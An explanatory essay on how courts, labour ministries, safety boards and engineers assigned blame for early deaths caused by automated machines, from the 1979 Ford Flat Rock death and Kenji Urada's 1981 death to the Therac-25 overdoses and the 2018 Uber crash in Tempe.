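# How Early Robot and Automation Deaths Were Blamed and Remembered

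## The accidents, the parties and the bodies that assigned blame

Lawyers, safety engineers and journalists still refer to a handful of deaths that automated machines caused between 1979 and 2018 in factories, in cancer clinics and on a street in Arizona. After each death, somebody had to establish what had happened and who was responsible. Their findings are not fully consistent, in part because courts, labour ministries, engineers and safety boards try to answer different questions.

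Robert Williams worked for Ford at its casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. On January 26, 1979, he went into an automated storage system to look into a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him, according to Judge Sullivan's opinion in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 1987). A jury awarded his estate $10 million against Litton Systems, the manufacturer.

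Kenji Urada, a worker at Kawasaki Heavy Industries' Akashi plant in western Japan, died in July 1981. He was inspecting and servicing equipment beside a robot when the robot's arm pressed into his back and ruptured his internal organs, according to Fujimori's study for Japan's labour ministry, *産業用ロボットの特別規制について* ("On the special regulation of industrial robots").

Between June 1985 and January 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Some died of the radiation and others survived with serious injuries. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which they pieced together from lawsuits and government agency files.

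On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car controlled by an automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. (Her name comes from press coverage such as WLRN's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019); the federal accident report refers to her only as the pedestrian.) The safety operator, whose job was to watch the system from the driver's seat and take over when it failed, was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

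In a fifth, less famous case, a robot at a Michigan die-casting company pinned a 34-year-old operator against a steel pole in July 1984, and he died five days later.

### What counted as a robot

In *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee*, Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) called the 1984 case the first publicly documented robot-related death in the United States, although Williams had died in the same state five years earlier. Some of the discrepancy may be due to differences in what counted as a "robot".

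*Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), written at the Japanese labour ministry's institute for industrial safety, found no agreed definition of an industrial robot, at a time when Japan had more than 90,000 of them at work. The Japanese industrial standard only classified robots, from mechanical arms that a person steers by hand to ones that sense their surroundings and decide what to do. Some Americans wanted to reserve the word for the more advanced models. The definition used by the Robot Institute of America, a trade body, required a "reprogrammable multi-functional manipulator", where a manipulator is a machine that works like a human arm. Japan's 1983 safety ordinance required a manipulator and a memory that directs it automatically, according to *Labor Law*, a review of that year's legislation by Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito. The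 ordinance therefore covered machines with a fixed sequence of movements, which the American wording seems to exclude.

For most purposes, an industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine with a mechanical arm that moves parts or tools automatically. The vehicle that killed Williams may not fit that description, regardless of what the judges called it. The Therac-25 and the Uber car are not industrial robots, but as with the factory machines, a program rather than a person directly controlled the dangerous motion or beam.

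Kawaguchi and colleagues avoided the problem by ignoring how advanced a machine was. They considered any machine with a powerful arm that could move freely in many directions and run on its own, and asked how it could hurt people in ways that older machinery could not.

A robot's arm sweeps through the open space around its base and may drop or throw what it is holding, whereas the hazardous part of a conventional machine is usually inside the machine, where a guard can cover it. A crane also moves loads through space where people work, but a person controls it throughout.

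The other difference is that a robot can restart without warning. A stationary robot may have finished its program, may have been switched off, or may be waiting for a signal from the next machine in the line. These look the same to a person walking up to it. In one accident that Kawaguchi and colleagues described, a worker noticed a badly machined part on a conveyor, saw that the loading robot had stopped, and climbed up to remove the part. They inferred that this tripped a limit switch (a switch that detects when something has reached a given position), which signalled the robot to continue. The arm came down on the worker's back. This could have happened without anything breaking or anyone pressing a button. Even a slow arm can hit someone from behind, because the victim does not see it in time to get clear.

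The work envelope, a term that recurs in arguments about such accidents, is all the space that a robot's moving parts can reach, including the space behind it. The back end of the robot pinned the die-casting operator. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from the American government's institute for workplace health research, noted that he had apparently thought the area behind the arm was safe.

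An interlock is a device that stops a machine or blocks an action when an unsafe condition exists. The usual factory example is a gate in a fence. *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987), from OSHA, the federal agency that enforces American workplace safety law, described how opening any gate should stop all automatic operation, and how restarting should require closing the gate and then working a switch outside the fence. This protects only people who use the gate. Interlocks can also be inside a machine. AECL, the Canadian state-owned company that made the Therac-20 and its successor, the Therac-25, gave the older machine mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when the settings did not match, but relied largely on software for this in the newer one.

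Lockout means cutting a machine's power and securing it so that nobody can restart it while a person is inside. OSHA recommended a separate circuit breaker for each robot that locks only in the "off" position, and told employers to neutralise springs and other stored energy before anyone started a repair. Unlike an interlock, lockout depends on somebody remembering to do it and being willing to stop the line.

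Some jobs can't be done with the robot locked out. In the 1980s, workers mostly programmed a robot by guiding it through its task with a hand-held control box, often from inside the envelope, which requires the robot to have power. For this work, OSHA's guidance instead called for limiting the robot's speed to ten inches a second.

### The people and firms in range of blame

In the factory cases, the victim is nearly always a candidate for blame, because most victims had stepped into the machine's space. Sanderson and colleagues wrote that the "major factor" in the 1984 death may have been the worker's behaviour, since his training course had warned against entering the robot's envelope while it was running.

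That man was also the robot's operator. In other cases the operator and the victim were different people, such as when a hospital technician was at the Therac-25's keyboard or a woman was in the driver's seat in Tempe. In a Japanese welding shop, an operator pressed the start button without checking whether anyone was near the robot, and the arm crushed a colleague against a frame.

Other parties influence an accident without being at the scene. The employer decides on fences, training and staffing, and the manufacturer decides what the machine can do and which safety devices come with it. The regulator may have written a weak rule or none. The programmer may be at the scene or far from it. In the Therac-25 and Uber cases, programmers were software developers who worked for the firm that built the system, a long way from the accident. In a 1980s factory, the programmer was often the trained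 operator with the control box, and so was among the people most likely to get hurt.

At Flat Rock, Ford employed the victim and Litton had built the machine, so each company could blame the other. In Tempe, a single company, Uber, employed the safety operator, had developed the driving system and had modified the Volvo that carried it.

Popular accounts tend to blame the machine itself. Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* tells Williams's story under the heading "Robot Kills Auto Worker". None of the official bodies treated a machine as a party, because of a distinction that people often blur when they talk about blame.

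### Cause, fault and liability

A person, firm or machine causes a death by doing something without which it would not have happened. A party is at fault if it fell short of a standard, such as reasonable care, a safety rule or a promise, and liable if it has a legal duty to pay for the harm. A machine can cause a death, but it cannot be at fault and has no assets to pay with. People and firms that cause a death are often also at fault and liable, but these cases show that one of the three can be true without the others.

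At the Therac-25 clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine kept pausing, its display indicated that the patient had received no dose, and the operator repeatedly pressed the "proceed" key. Those keystrokes very probably contributed to the patient's injury. They are hard to fault, however, because they were standard procedure, as Leveson and Turner point out, on a machine that paused often and had never harmed anyone there.

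Williams's family could not sue Ford, his employer, for negligence. Under the exclusive-remedy rule, an injured worker or the family receives workers' compensation instead, so a lawsuit over his death had to be brought against someone else. Litton argued that Ford had promised to train its employees and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on, and had done neither. It sought indemnity, which would have made Ford repay what Litton had paid out. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Levin (1989), writing for the Michigan Supreme Court, refused it because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such damages and the claim against Litton had been about Litton's own negligence. The court did not need to decide whether Ford had been careless, and left that question open.

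A party can also be liable without being at fault, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's negligence. The law treats such a party more favorably than one at fault. An opinion from Michigan Courts (2022) still cites the Williams case for the rule that, without an express contract, indemnity is available only to someone "free of negligence or fault".

Payment is also a poor guide to fault because a company can settle without admitting any. After the verdict, Litton settled with the estate for less than $10 million, and the agreement stated that Litton did not admit negligence.

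### What each body sets out to decide

The table gives the best-known record for each case. "Party named" means the party blamed in that record, rightly or wrongly.

| Case | Main record | Body | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, 1979 | Opinions by Sullivan and Levin | Michigan civil courts | Litton, which the jury found negligent; no finding on Ford |
| Urada, 1981 | Labour ministry documents, which Fujimori reviews | Hyogo Labour Standards Bureau and the labour ministry | Urada in a press account; employers in the rules of 1983 |
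| Die-casting operator, 1984 | NIOSH alert; article by Sanderson and colleagues | NIOSH | The victim, tentatively |
| Therac-25 patients, 1985–87 | Study by Leveson and Turner | Independent researchers | No single party; most criticism falls on AECL |
| Herzberg, 2018 | Federal accident report | National Transportation Safety Board | The safety operator; then Uber, the pedestrian and Arizona's transportation department |

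A civil court decides who pays damages, but only among the parties brought before it and only on the claims they make. The Williams verdict therefore addresses Litton's liability and leaves Ford's conduct open. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty of an offence, and it requires much stronger proof, so a firm may owe millions in damages without having committed a crime. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety operator but not Uber.

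Labour inspectors look for a duty that somebody failed to carry out, and Japanese law places most of those duties on the employer. Fujimori explains that makers of boilers and cranes need approval before their machines go into use, whereas robots are outside that system and their designers have only a general obligation to try to make them safe. An inspector applying these rules will mostly find employers at fault, or workers who ignored their employer's instructions. In 1981 Japan had general machinery rules but none for robots. The Hyogo bureau's conclusion about Urada is known in English mainly through *Homicidial robot* (2020), a blog repost of what looks like a newspaper story of the time. In that account the bureau said Urada had entered a prohibited area to repair the robot, but this is thin evidence for an official finding. American inspectors have had even less to go on, since OSHA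 has no standards specific to robotics, according to its *Robotics* page, only general ones such as its lockout rule.

Unlike an inspectorate, NIOSH studied the 1984 death as part of a research programme to "identify and rank factors which increase the risk of fatal injury", in the words of its *Fatal Accident Summary Report*. Its team arrived about a month after the accident, with the employer's voluntary cooperation. The article by Sanderson and colleagues puts the victim's behaviour first among the causes, but much of its advice concerns the workplace: full fencing in place of rails, and no more "safety poles" like the one he died against. NIOSH's research role helps to explain this difference, since a factor can rank high as a cause and still be a poor target for prevention.

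The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to prevent future ones. It disclaims any assignment of fault or blame, and a federal statute keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. But it must state a probable cause, its formal explanation of why an accident happened. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause of the Tempe crash as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Most readers will take that as blame, despite the disclaimer. The board's six recommendations, however, went to the federal road-safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state motor-vehicle officials and Uber. Three of them treated operator inattention as a risk that developers should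 plan for and regulators should check.

Engineers ask which conditions led to a failure and what could have interrupted the sequence. Kawaguchi and colleagues studied robots in general with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. Leveson and Turner traced the failures of one machine, the Therac-25. They considered it "usually a serious mistake" to attribute an accident to a single cause, which is close to what the NTSB's procedure requires. Unlike an official inquiry, Leveson and Turner could not compel anyone to talk. As Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, and the two researchers had to infer much of what they say about AECL's software development from letters and testimony. Some of that testimony exists only because patients sued.

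## Court records: the 1979 Ford casting plant death

Ford's Flat Rock plant cast metal parts and kept them in storage racks, and an automated system fetched them. Litton's Unit Handling Systems division designed and made the system for Ford. It was five storeys high, and one-ton carts ran through it on rubber wheels, using mechanical arms to put castings on the shelves or take them off. *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press report on the trial printed in The Michigan Daily, gives these details. Robert Williams, aged 25, was one of three men who operated the system.

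According to trial testimony, the machine had been giving workers apparently wrong counts of the parts on its shelves. The family's lawyers said it had also been working too slowly. Somebody asked Williams to climb up and get the parts himself, and while he was on a rack, one cart's arm hit him in the head. Tim Kiska of the Knight-Ridder news service gave a similar account in a report that Levine copied onto Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Kiska added that the machine kept running for about 30 minutes, until workers noticed Williams was missing and found his body.

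The appeals court's account differs from the newspapers' on several points.

| | Newspaper reports, August 1983 | Court of Appeals, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of death | January 25 | January 26 |
| What hit him | A cart's arm, in the head | A transfer vehicle, which struck him from behind and crushed him |
| Why he was in the racks | Someone had asked him to fetch parts | To investigate a malfunction |

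The newspapers are probably right about the date. Kiska reported that one of Williams's children turned two that day, which a family would remember, while the date did not matter to the point of law the appeals judges were deciding. The two descriptions of the collision are compatible because the arms were part of the carts.

It is harder to establish why Williams was in the racks, and the reason matters more for blame. If a supervisor sent him to fetch parts from a machine that was still running, Ford seems to bear much of the responsibility. If he went in on his own initiative to look at a fault, his training and whether anyone had told him to use the lockout matter more. Neither newspaper report names the person who asked him to climb up. Kiska's source for the request was the family's lawyers, who could not collect anything from Ford and so had little to gain by making it look bad, though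 they did have a reason to show that Williams was where his job required him to be.

It is also unclear whether the machine hit Williams because it was malfunctioning. Levin, in the Michigan Supreme Court, wrote that a "malfunctioning robotic machine" struck him. But the only malfunctions in the newspaper reports are the wrong counts and the slow service, which were why Williams was in the cart's path but would not have made the cart more likely to hit someone. A cart working exactly as Litton had designed it could have killed him, in which case the problem was the design, or the practice of letting people climb in while the system was on.

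### The verdict and the settlement

Sandra Williams, his widow, sued on behalf of the estate. She alleged that Litton had been negligent in designing, making and supplying the system and in failing to warn her husband of foreseeable dangers. She also claimed strict liability and breach of warranty. Negligence concerns how a company behaved, whereas under an implied warranty the law treats the seller as having promised that the product is reasonably safe for its intended use.

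Judge Charles Kaufman tried the case in Wayne County, which includes Detroit. On August 9, 1983, after two and a half hours of deliberation, a jury of three men and three women found Litton liable for negligence and breach of implied warranty. The $10 million went to Williams's widow, three children, mother and five sisters. Kiska reported that the award was believed to be the largest for personal injury in Michigan's history.

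The family's case was about missing safeguards. Joan Lovell, one of their lawyers, said that if the company did not want people in the racks while the robot was moving, it should have installed safety devices. "Human beings are more important than production," she told Kiska. Robert Knapp, a spokesman for Litton, told the AP that "our equipment was not at fault" and that the sum was "totally excessive".

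According to the Computer History Museum's summary of the suit, the family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. That can't be entirely right, because Litton had supplied a lockout system. The family's lawyers had a narrower, more plausible complaint that the robot lacked a warning that would have alerted Williams even if nobody had turned the lockout on.

In January 1984 newspapers reported that the award had risen to $15 million. Interest probably explains the increase. Under Michigan's *MCL 600.6013*, interest on a judgment starts on the day the plaintiff files the complaint. For suits filed before June 1980, the rate is 6% a year up to June 1, 1980, and 12%, compounded annually, from then until the defendant pays. Ten million dollars at 12% from June 1980 to January 1984 comes to about $15.1 million. The 6% period could have added at most about $800,000,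 because Williams had died only sixteen months before the rate changed. Michigan courts disagreed about whether to compound that earlier interest until the state's Supreme Court ruled against it in *Gage v. Ford Motor Co* (Brickley, 1985). This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic and assumes that the estate had sued by the middle of 1980. But the calculated total is close to the reported one, and a second jury or a judge's decision to increase the damages would be a much less plausible explanation.

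Litton settled with the family for less than the $10 million award that most accounts mention, without admitting fault. Interest was accumulating at 12%, so losing a long appeal would have been expensive for Litton. By settling, the family avoided the risk that a higher court would cut or overturn the award.

### Litton's attempt to recover from Ford

Litton had brought Ford into the case before the trial by filing a third-party complaint, which claimed that Ford should reimburse Litton for whatever the plaintiff won. After the settlement, Litton amended the complaint to allege that Ford had broken its promise about the lockout and had not sent Williams to the training that Litton provided.

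A company that thinks it has paid for someone else's share of an accident usually seeks contribution, which makes each wrongdoer pay part of the damages. Litton could not do this because Michigan courts had held that the exclusive-remedy rule, which protected Ford from a negligence suit by Williams's family, also protected it from claims for contribution. Without that extension, the rule would have protected employers much less, since an injured worker could sue the manufacturer and the manufacturer could then recover part of the damages from the employer.

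So Litton asked for indemnity instead. In Michigan, indemnity can rest on the common law, an implied contract or an express contract. Litton had no express contract, so it had to rely on the other two.

The 2022 opinion from Michigan Courts describes common-law indemnity as restitution for a party held liable because of another's wrongful act. Lawyers call that party's liability "passive". But the family had accused Litton of "active" negligence, meaning its own mistakes in designing the system and failing to warn people about it. Michigan courts did not allow common-law indemnity to a party accused only of active negligence.

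Litton's better argument was that Ford's promises about training and the lockout created an implied contract to pay if Ford broke them. The trial judge refused to dismiss this claim, relying on *Hill v. Sullivan Equipment Co* (1978), a Michigan case about a worker whose arm was caught in a screw conveyor. The conveyor's manufacturer said that it had designed a protective cover and that the employer had insisted on doing without one. The Court of Appeals let the manufacturer pursue the employer. Some later panels read *Hill* more narrowly, as allowing a manufacturer to try to prove that it was free of active fault if it alleged that the employer's negligence was the only cause of the injury. Litton now made that allegation against Ford.

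Judge Sullivan, writing for the Court of Appeals in 1987, called the law of indemnity "hardly a model of clarity" and held that *Hill* had been a mistake. His reasoning leaves a manufacturer almost no way to win indemnity. If Ford's negligence was the only cause of Williams's death, Litton would have had a complete defence against the family and owed nothing for Ford to reimburse. If Litton's negligence was one of the causes, Litton would have been actively at fault and ineligible for indemnity. Litton had tried to avoid this dilemma by settling before the trial court entered a judgment against it and then disputing its own negligence in the claim against Ford. Sullivan answered that Litton should have won that argument against the family.

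A footnote in the opinion distinguishes a manufacturer's duty not to put defective products on the market from an employer's duty to supervise and instruct the people who use them. Even if an employer breaks a promise to train its workers, a manufacturer that loses a lawsuit loses because it breached its own duty, so in most cases it cannot recover from the company that bought the machine.

Sullivan also dismissed a claim that Ford had breached a warranty of workmanlike service, because Ford had not performed any service for Litton. The court declined to adopt Litton's last request, comparative indemnity, under which Ford would have repaid an amount based on its degree of fault.

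The Michigan Supreme Court affirmed the decision on December 28, 1989. Litton had asked why fault should matter when an indemnity contract is implied, since a company can collect under an express one even if it was at fault. Levin answered that the workers' compensation law had freed employers from liability for damages over workplace injuries. An employer may agree to take that liability back, but a court should not assume that it has done so merely because it promised to train people. Companies know about the exclusive-remedy rule when they sign contracts and can write in indemnity if they want it. Levin added that any change in the law would have to come from the legislature.

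Only two justices, Brickley and Griffin, joined Levin's reasoning. Three others, Cavanagh, Boyle and Archer, agreed only that Litton should lose. The division seems to have had little effect, perhaps because the basic rule was older than the case. The 2022 opinion cites both Levin's opinion and a 1972 decision for that rule. *The Uniform Commercial Code* (2014), an article in the state's bar journal, warns companies without an express agreement that they must plead and prove that they were free from fault.

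During the same period, Michigan was making manufacturers easier to sue. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, traces this change in a history of the state's product liability law. In 1970, as an appeals judge, Levin had urged Michigan to drop its legal fictions and openly recognise a theory of "products liability". Justice Boyle wrote in 1984 that technical rules had "gradually given way" where they threatened manufacturers' accountability. Judges had made many of those rules and could relax them, but the employer's protection came from a statute, which the judges in Williams's case left in place. Together, the relaxed rules and the statute directed lawsuits over workplace machines, and the public blame that came with them, towards the machines' manufacturers.

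### Who pays, and for whose fault

Ford won because it would not have had to pay even if everything Litton alleged about the training and the lockout was true, so no court decided Ford's share of the fault. Sullivan remarked that the trial evidence had not supported Litton's claim to be blameless. This rules out Ford being the only party at fault, but Ford could still have been mostly at fault or hardly at fault.

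What a party pays can differ widely from its share of the fault, as an invented example shows. Suppose a jury sets damages at $10 million and privately thinks Litton was 40% at fault, Ford 50% and Williams 10%. Michigan law at the time generally made each liable defendant responsible for all the damages, less a deduction for the victim's own carelessness. Under a rule of proportionate shares, each party instead pays only for its own percentage. The result then depends heavily on whether Ford, as the employer, keeps its protection. The table leaves out interest and workers' compensation benefits.

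| Rule | Litton pays | Ford pays | Loss left with the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan law of the time | $9 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| Proportionate shares, employer still protected | $4 million | Nothing | $6 million |
| Proportionate shares, employer open to suit | $4 million | $5 million | $1 million |

Under the old rule, Ford pays nothing despite having the largest share of the fault, and Litton pays more than twice its share. (If the judge told the jury to ignore Ford and compare only Litton and Williams, Williams would have 10 parts of the fault out of 50, and Litton would owe $8 million.) Litton has good reason to call this unfair, but limiting Litton to its own share would move Ford's $5 million onto the family, which seems worse. Under the comparative indemnity that Litton asked for, the family would collect $9 million from Litton, and Litton would recover $5 million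 from Ford. But this would also have ended much of the protection that employers receive in exchange for paying compensation regardless of fault.

Michigan later passed a statute on dividing fault among the parties. In a construction accident case (opinion on FindLaw), the Michigan Supreme Court held that the statute does not invalidate express indemnity clauses between businesses. A robot manufacturer can therefore still shift the cost of an accident to a customer who signs such a clause. Who pays may then depend on bargaining power rather than on who was careless.

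The 1983 verdict is decent evidence that Litton was negligent, that the system was not reasonably safe, and that this helped to cause Williams's death. Six jurors heard the testimony and thought all this more likely than not. But the finding of negligence doesn't include the specific fault, and neither newspaper report explains which of the family's complaints persuaded the jurors. They may have objected to the silent carts, the lack of a warning to workers or something else in the design. An engineer trying to prevent a similar death would need to know which it was.

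### Later suits over factory robots

Michael Payne's family was less successful in court. Payne operated and programmed a robot at Superior Industries' aluminium car wheel plant in Fayetteville, Arkansas. On the evening of September 27, 1994, he told his co-workers to take a break and stayed in the robot's cell. One of them returned to find him pinned between the robot's gripper arm and a wheel inside a drilling machine. He died two days later. Nobody had seen the accident. His estate sued the robot's manufacturer and lost without a trial. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld that result in *Payne v. ABB Flexible Automation, Inc.* (1997).

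ABB, the manufacturer, relied on two reports. OSHA's report did not attribute the accident to a defect in the robot, and cited Superior for removing safety devices from a robot cell and letting employees into the robot's immediate working area. OSHA later deleted the citation and waived the penalty after an informal meeting at which Superior agreed to fix the problems. Superior's own accident report named Payne's inattention as the primary factor. It said that he had entered the cell without locking it out and had run the robot at 100% test speed, when the company's rules allowed only 25%. This report, the main account of Payne's errors, was written jointly by employees of Superior and ABB, the two companies with the most to lose.

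The estate did not submit a sworn statement or a deposition in reply. It relied on five facts that ABB had admitted, some of which sound damaging. The robot did not meet part of the American safety standard on slow-speed operation. A programming error could make a robot move unexpectedly. If programmed to, the robot could pause before a fast movement, and a signal from other equipment could change its movements without warning. This is close to the hazard Kawaguchi and colleagues had described in Japan in 1982. Finally, the robot had no sensor to detect a person entering its space.

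The judges accepted all five admissions and found that none of them explained this death. The slow-speed standard was irrelevant because the evidence showed the robot running at full test speed. The estate had not shown that other equipment was sending this robot signals, or that anyone had programmed it to pause and then move quickly. The estate also had to show that the lack of a sensor made the robot defective and caused the death, and to rule out other causes that the evidence supported, rather than just assert that a sensor would have prevented the accident.

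Payne's estate had the burden of proof and offered very little evidence, so its loss does not establish that the robot was safe or that Payne died through his own carelessness. An expert witness might have been able to challenge the companies' report or argue that a careful manufacturer would have fitted a sensor. Williams's family, unlike Payne's, reached a jury, and that difference may be due as much to how the lawyers prepared the cases as to the machines.

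The record of Wanda Holbrook's death in 2015 is much fuller. She was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a Michigan factory that made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. Prodomax, a Canadian company, had designed and built the assembly line from other firms' robots. *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (Jarbou, 2021) set out the most likely sequence of events, and both sides accepted most of it.

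The line consisted of enclosed zones with retractable walls between them. Before entering a zone, a worker was supposed to press a button at its door, which stopped the robots in that zone and raised the walls so that robots from neighbouring zones could not reach in. On July 7, a robot in zone 150 reached over a lowered wall into zone 140 to collect a hitch, failed to pull it free, and stopped with its arm across the wall. Holbrook entered zone 150, but she needed to be in zone 140 to free the robot. Instead of going round to that zone's door, she climbed over the wall, which the arm was holding down.

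As a result, zone 140 still had power and the wall between it and zone 130 stayed low. Sensors in zone 140 told the robots in zone 130 when a fixture was empty and ready for a new part, but a part that shifted by four millimetres could trigger a false signal. This apparently happened after Holbrook moved the jammed robot out of the way. A robot from zone 130 reached in with another hitch and crushed her head.

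Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, a list of news items on the case, refers to a "faulty robot". According to Jarbou, the robot that killed Wanda Holbrook followed its program after the sensors reported an empty fixture. If anything was faulty, it was the sensing or the decision to keep the neighbouring zones running.

Much of the litigation was about which companies should be defendants. Holbrook's husband, William, sued five companies, but not her employer, which Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman’s Death* lists as a nonparty. Safety officials had fined the employer $7,000 over the missing lockout, according to Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers*. Bloomberg Law's *‘Killer Robot’ Suit Awaits Ruling on Japanese Maker* (2018) reports that the parties were still arguing over whether a Michigan court had jurisdiction over Fanuc,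 the Japanese robot manufacturer. Another robot maker left the case in 2019 because none of its machines was involved, and Fanuc left by agreement in 2021. Flex-N-Gate, the employer's affiliate that had hired Prodomax, won dismissal in September 2021, leaving Prodomax as the only defendant.

Prodomax argued that Holbrook had misused the line. A Michigan statute protects manufacturers from liability for misuse unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and her husband accepted that climbing the wall was misuse. Jarbou ruled against Prodomax because its engineering manager had testified that the walls were meant to stop people from crossing between zones even when lowered. The lowered wall stood only 37 inches above a platform in front of it. Prodomax could not easily claim that crossing was unforeseeable when it had built the walls to prevent it. By contrast, Superior's report on Payne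 treated his breaches of the rules as the main explanation for his death, and his estate never got far enough to ask whether ABB should have expected them.

The husband lost on a different question. He wanted to sue for ordinary negligence over the program that controlled the line, because Michigan limits damages in product liability cases. Jarbou held that the program was a product, or at least part of the line's design, so the limit applied, with an exception for gross negligence. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) noted that courts had mostly found that software is not a product, and that this decision might be an outlier. The companies argued that the program was a product and the victim's family opposed this, although one might expect that classification to help victims.

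Within hours of Holbrook's death, someone had reprogrammed the line so that opening any door shut down all the zones involved in the accident. The husband argued that Prodomax should have programmed it that way from the start. The speed of the change suggests it was not technically difficult, although it would also have stopped more of the line for every small repair. Jarbou did not decide whether the original design was defective. She wrote that the line was perhaps as safe as anyone could reasonably expect, and that this would be a separate defence from the one Prodomax had raised.

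## Labour ministry records: the 1981 Kawasaki death and Japan's robot rules

The Michigan courts spent years deciding whether Ford, as Williams's employer, or Litton, as the robot's manufacturer, should bear the cost of his death. Kawasaki employed Kenji Urada and had also built the robot that killed him, under licence from the American firm Unimation. The most useful documents on his death come from Japan's labour ministry and its researchers, who wanted to know whether the existing safety rules could deal with this kind of machine.

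### How Urada died

Fujimori, who once ran a safety training centre in Tokyo, wrote the fullest of these accounts about four decades after the accident, which Japanese safety specialists call the "Urada case". Somebody had noticed a fault, and Urada was servicing equipment beside the robot when the arm caught him from behind. (The Japanese phrase could refer to a fault in the robot or in the other equipment.)

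Fujimori also uses the case as an example of a common type of accident. A robot stops, or gets out of step with the machines around it, and a worker enters its work envelope to fix the problem. The robot then suddenly resumes normal operation. If this is right, the robot that killed Urada was continuing its program while he was in the way, not malfunctioning.

The ministry's safety institute published a similar account in December 1982, as case 3 in the technical note by Kawaguchi and colleagues. A robot was linked to a shaving machine, which finishes metal parts such as gears. A worker found a problem with the machine, switched off the link, adjusted the machine using its manual controls, and switched the link back on. The robot, which had been on standby behind the worker, fully extended its arm and crushed the worker against the machine.

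Case 3 has no name, date or place, so any match with Urada is an inference. Both victims were dealing with a fault in or near a robot and working on equipment beside it when an arm resumed its normal work and came from behind them. Accidents like this were rare enough in 1981 and 1982 that the two cases could easily be the same accident.

The match with case 3 is plausible but far from certain, because there is also evidence against it. Sanderson and colleagues listed four robot deaths in Japan, and three of them closely resemble the three accidents in the technical note. One of these three is clearly case 3, although the list calls the shaving machine an "industrial planer". In the remaining death, a repairman climbed over a safety fence and a robot pushed him into a grinding machine, which is much closer to how English-language accounts describe Urada's death. Perhaps Urada was the repairman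 and case 3 happened to somebody else. Or the list may count Urada twice, because journalists and engineers had described his death differently and translators had turned one machine tool into two.

In the English accounts, Urada did something more obviously reckless. IFLScience's *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago* repeats a report that he leapt over a chain-fence barrier and then switched the robot on by accident. Other versions have him failing to switch it off properly in the first place. (Some foreign coverage went the other way and blamed the machine, as when the New Zealand newspaper item *Beware of robots!* passed on a story about a robot in a Japanese car factory that went "beserk".)

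The barrier and the accidental start are compatible with case 3, which begins with the worker already at the machine. The claim that he failed to switch the robot off is harder to reconcile with case 3, because that worker disconnected the robot for the whole repair and mistakenly reconnected it while still within its reach. That is a much easier mistake for a careful person to make, especially when the robot is motionless and out of sight.

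Fujimori does not mention a barrier. This is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because Fujimori was studying how regulations work and had little need to describe how Urada reached the machine.

The Hyogo Labour Standards Bureau, the local inspectorate, investigated before the death became public. It reportedly found that Urada had entered a prohibited area. Press reports from December 1981 add that it also thought workers did not know the robots well enough and that the machines needed stricter regulation. According to the same reports, his colleagues could not stop the robot because they did not know how to operate it, and Kawasaki later removed it and put man-high fences around the plant's two other robots. Even in the newspapers' version, the bureau seems to have faulted the employer's training and the state's rules as well as Urada, though most later retellings repeat only the finding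 about Urada.

### Robot faults and human mistakes

In July 1982 the ministry surveyed robot use across the country. Fujimori reports that the survey covered 190 workplaces and found six robot injuries in 1981, including Urada's death. In five of the six, the robot's arm had hit or trapped someone. This suggests that the arm was the main hazard, though six cases are too few to show much about causes.

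Kawaguchi and colleagues examined 18 near-misses from an earlier accident survey and attributed about half to faults in the robot and about half to people. Their table does not obviously support an even split. Its percentages convert to two cases in which somebody carelessly approached a robot, fourteen malfunctions of a robot or a nearby machine, and two other cases. To reach half, they must have either blamed people for some of the malfunctions, perhaps because someone had pressed the wrong button, or left out faults in the nearby machines.

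Twelve of the 18 near-misses in the table happened while someone was programming, testing, manually operating, inspecting or repairing a robot. These jobs require a person to be close to the robot.

Robots were also unreliable. Kawaguchi and colleagues cited a 1981 trade magazine survey in which about three quarters of robots averaged less than 1,000 hours between failures, and more than a quarter averaged less than 100. One car factory had about a dozen unexpected robot movements a year. In one incident there, a worker shut off the hydraulic power at the end of a job and the arm shot upwards.

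Emergency stops did not fully solve this. On some robots, the emergency stop held the arm with powered brakes and left the electricity on, so a fault could still move the arm. Workers on long production lines were also reluctant to use the emergency stop because it stopped the rest of the line too.

The authors concluded that people should no longer bear sole responsibility for preventing accidents, and that robots should detect an approaching person and respond safely. Their evidence supports this well. A worker can follow every rule and still be in the wrong place when a valve sticks or electrical noise disturbs the controls. Robots also broke down so often that factories had to keep sending people in to fix them.

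But they did not think robot makers could solve the problem alone. Each factory used its robots differently and connected them to different machines, so a robot that was safe when it left the maker might be dangerous once installed. For the time being, they wrote, safety would have to depend largely on the firms that used robots. They also complained that these firms did not publish reports of their accidents, which left each factory to learn from its own.

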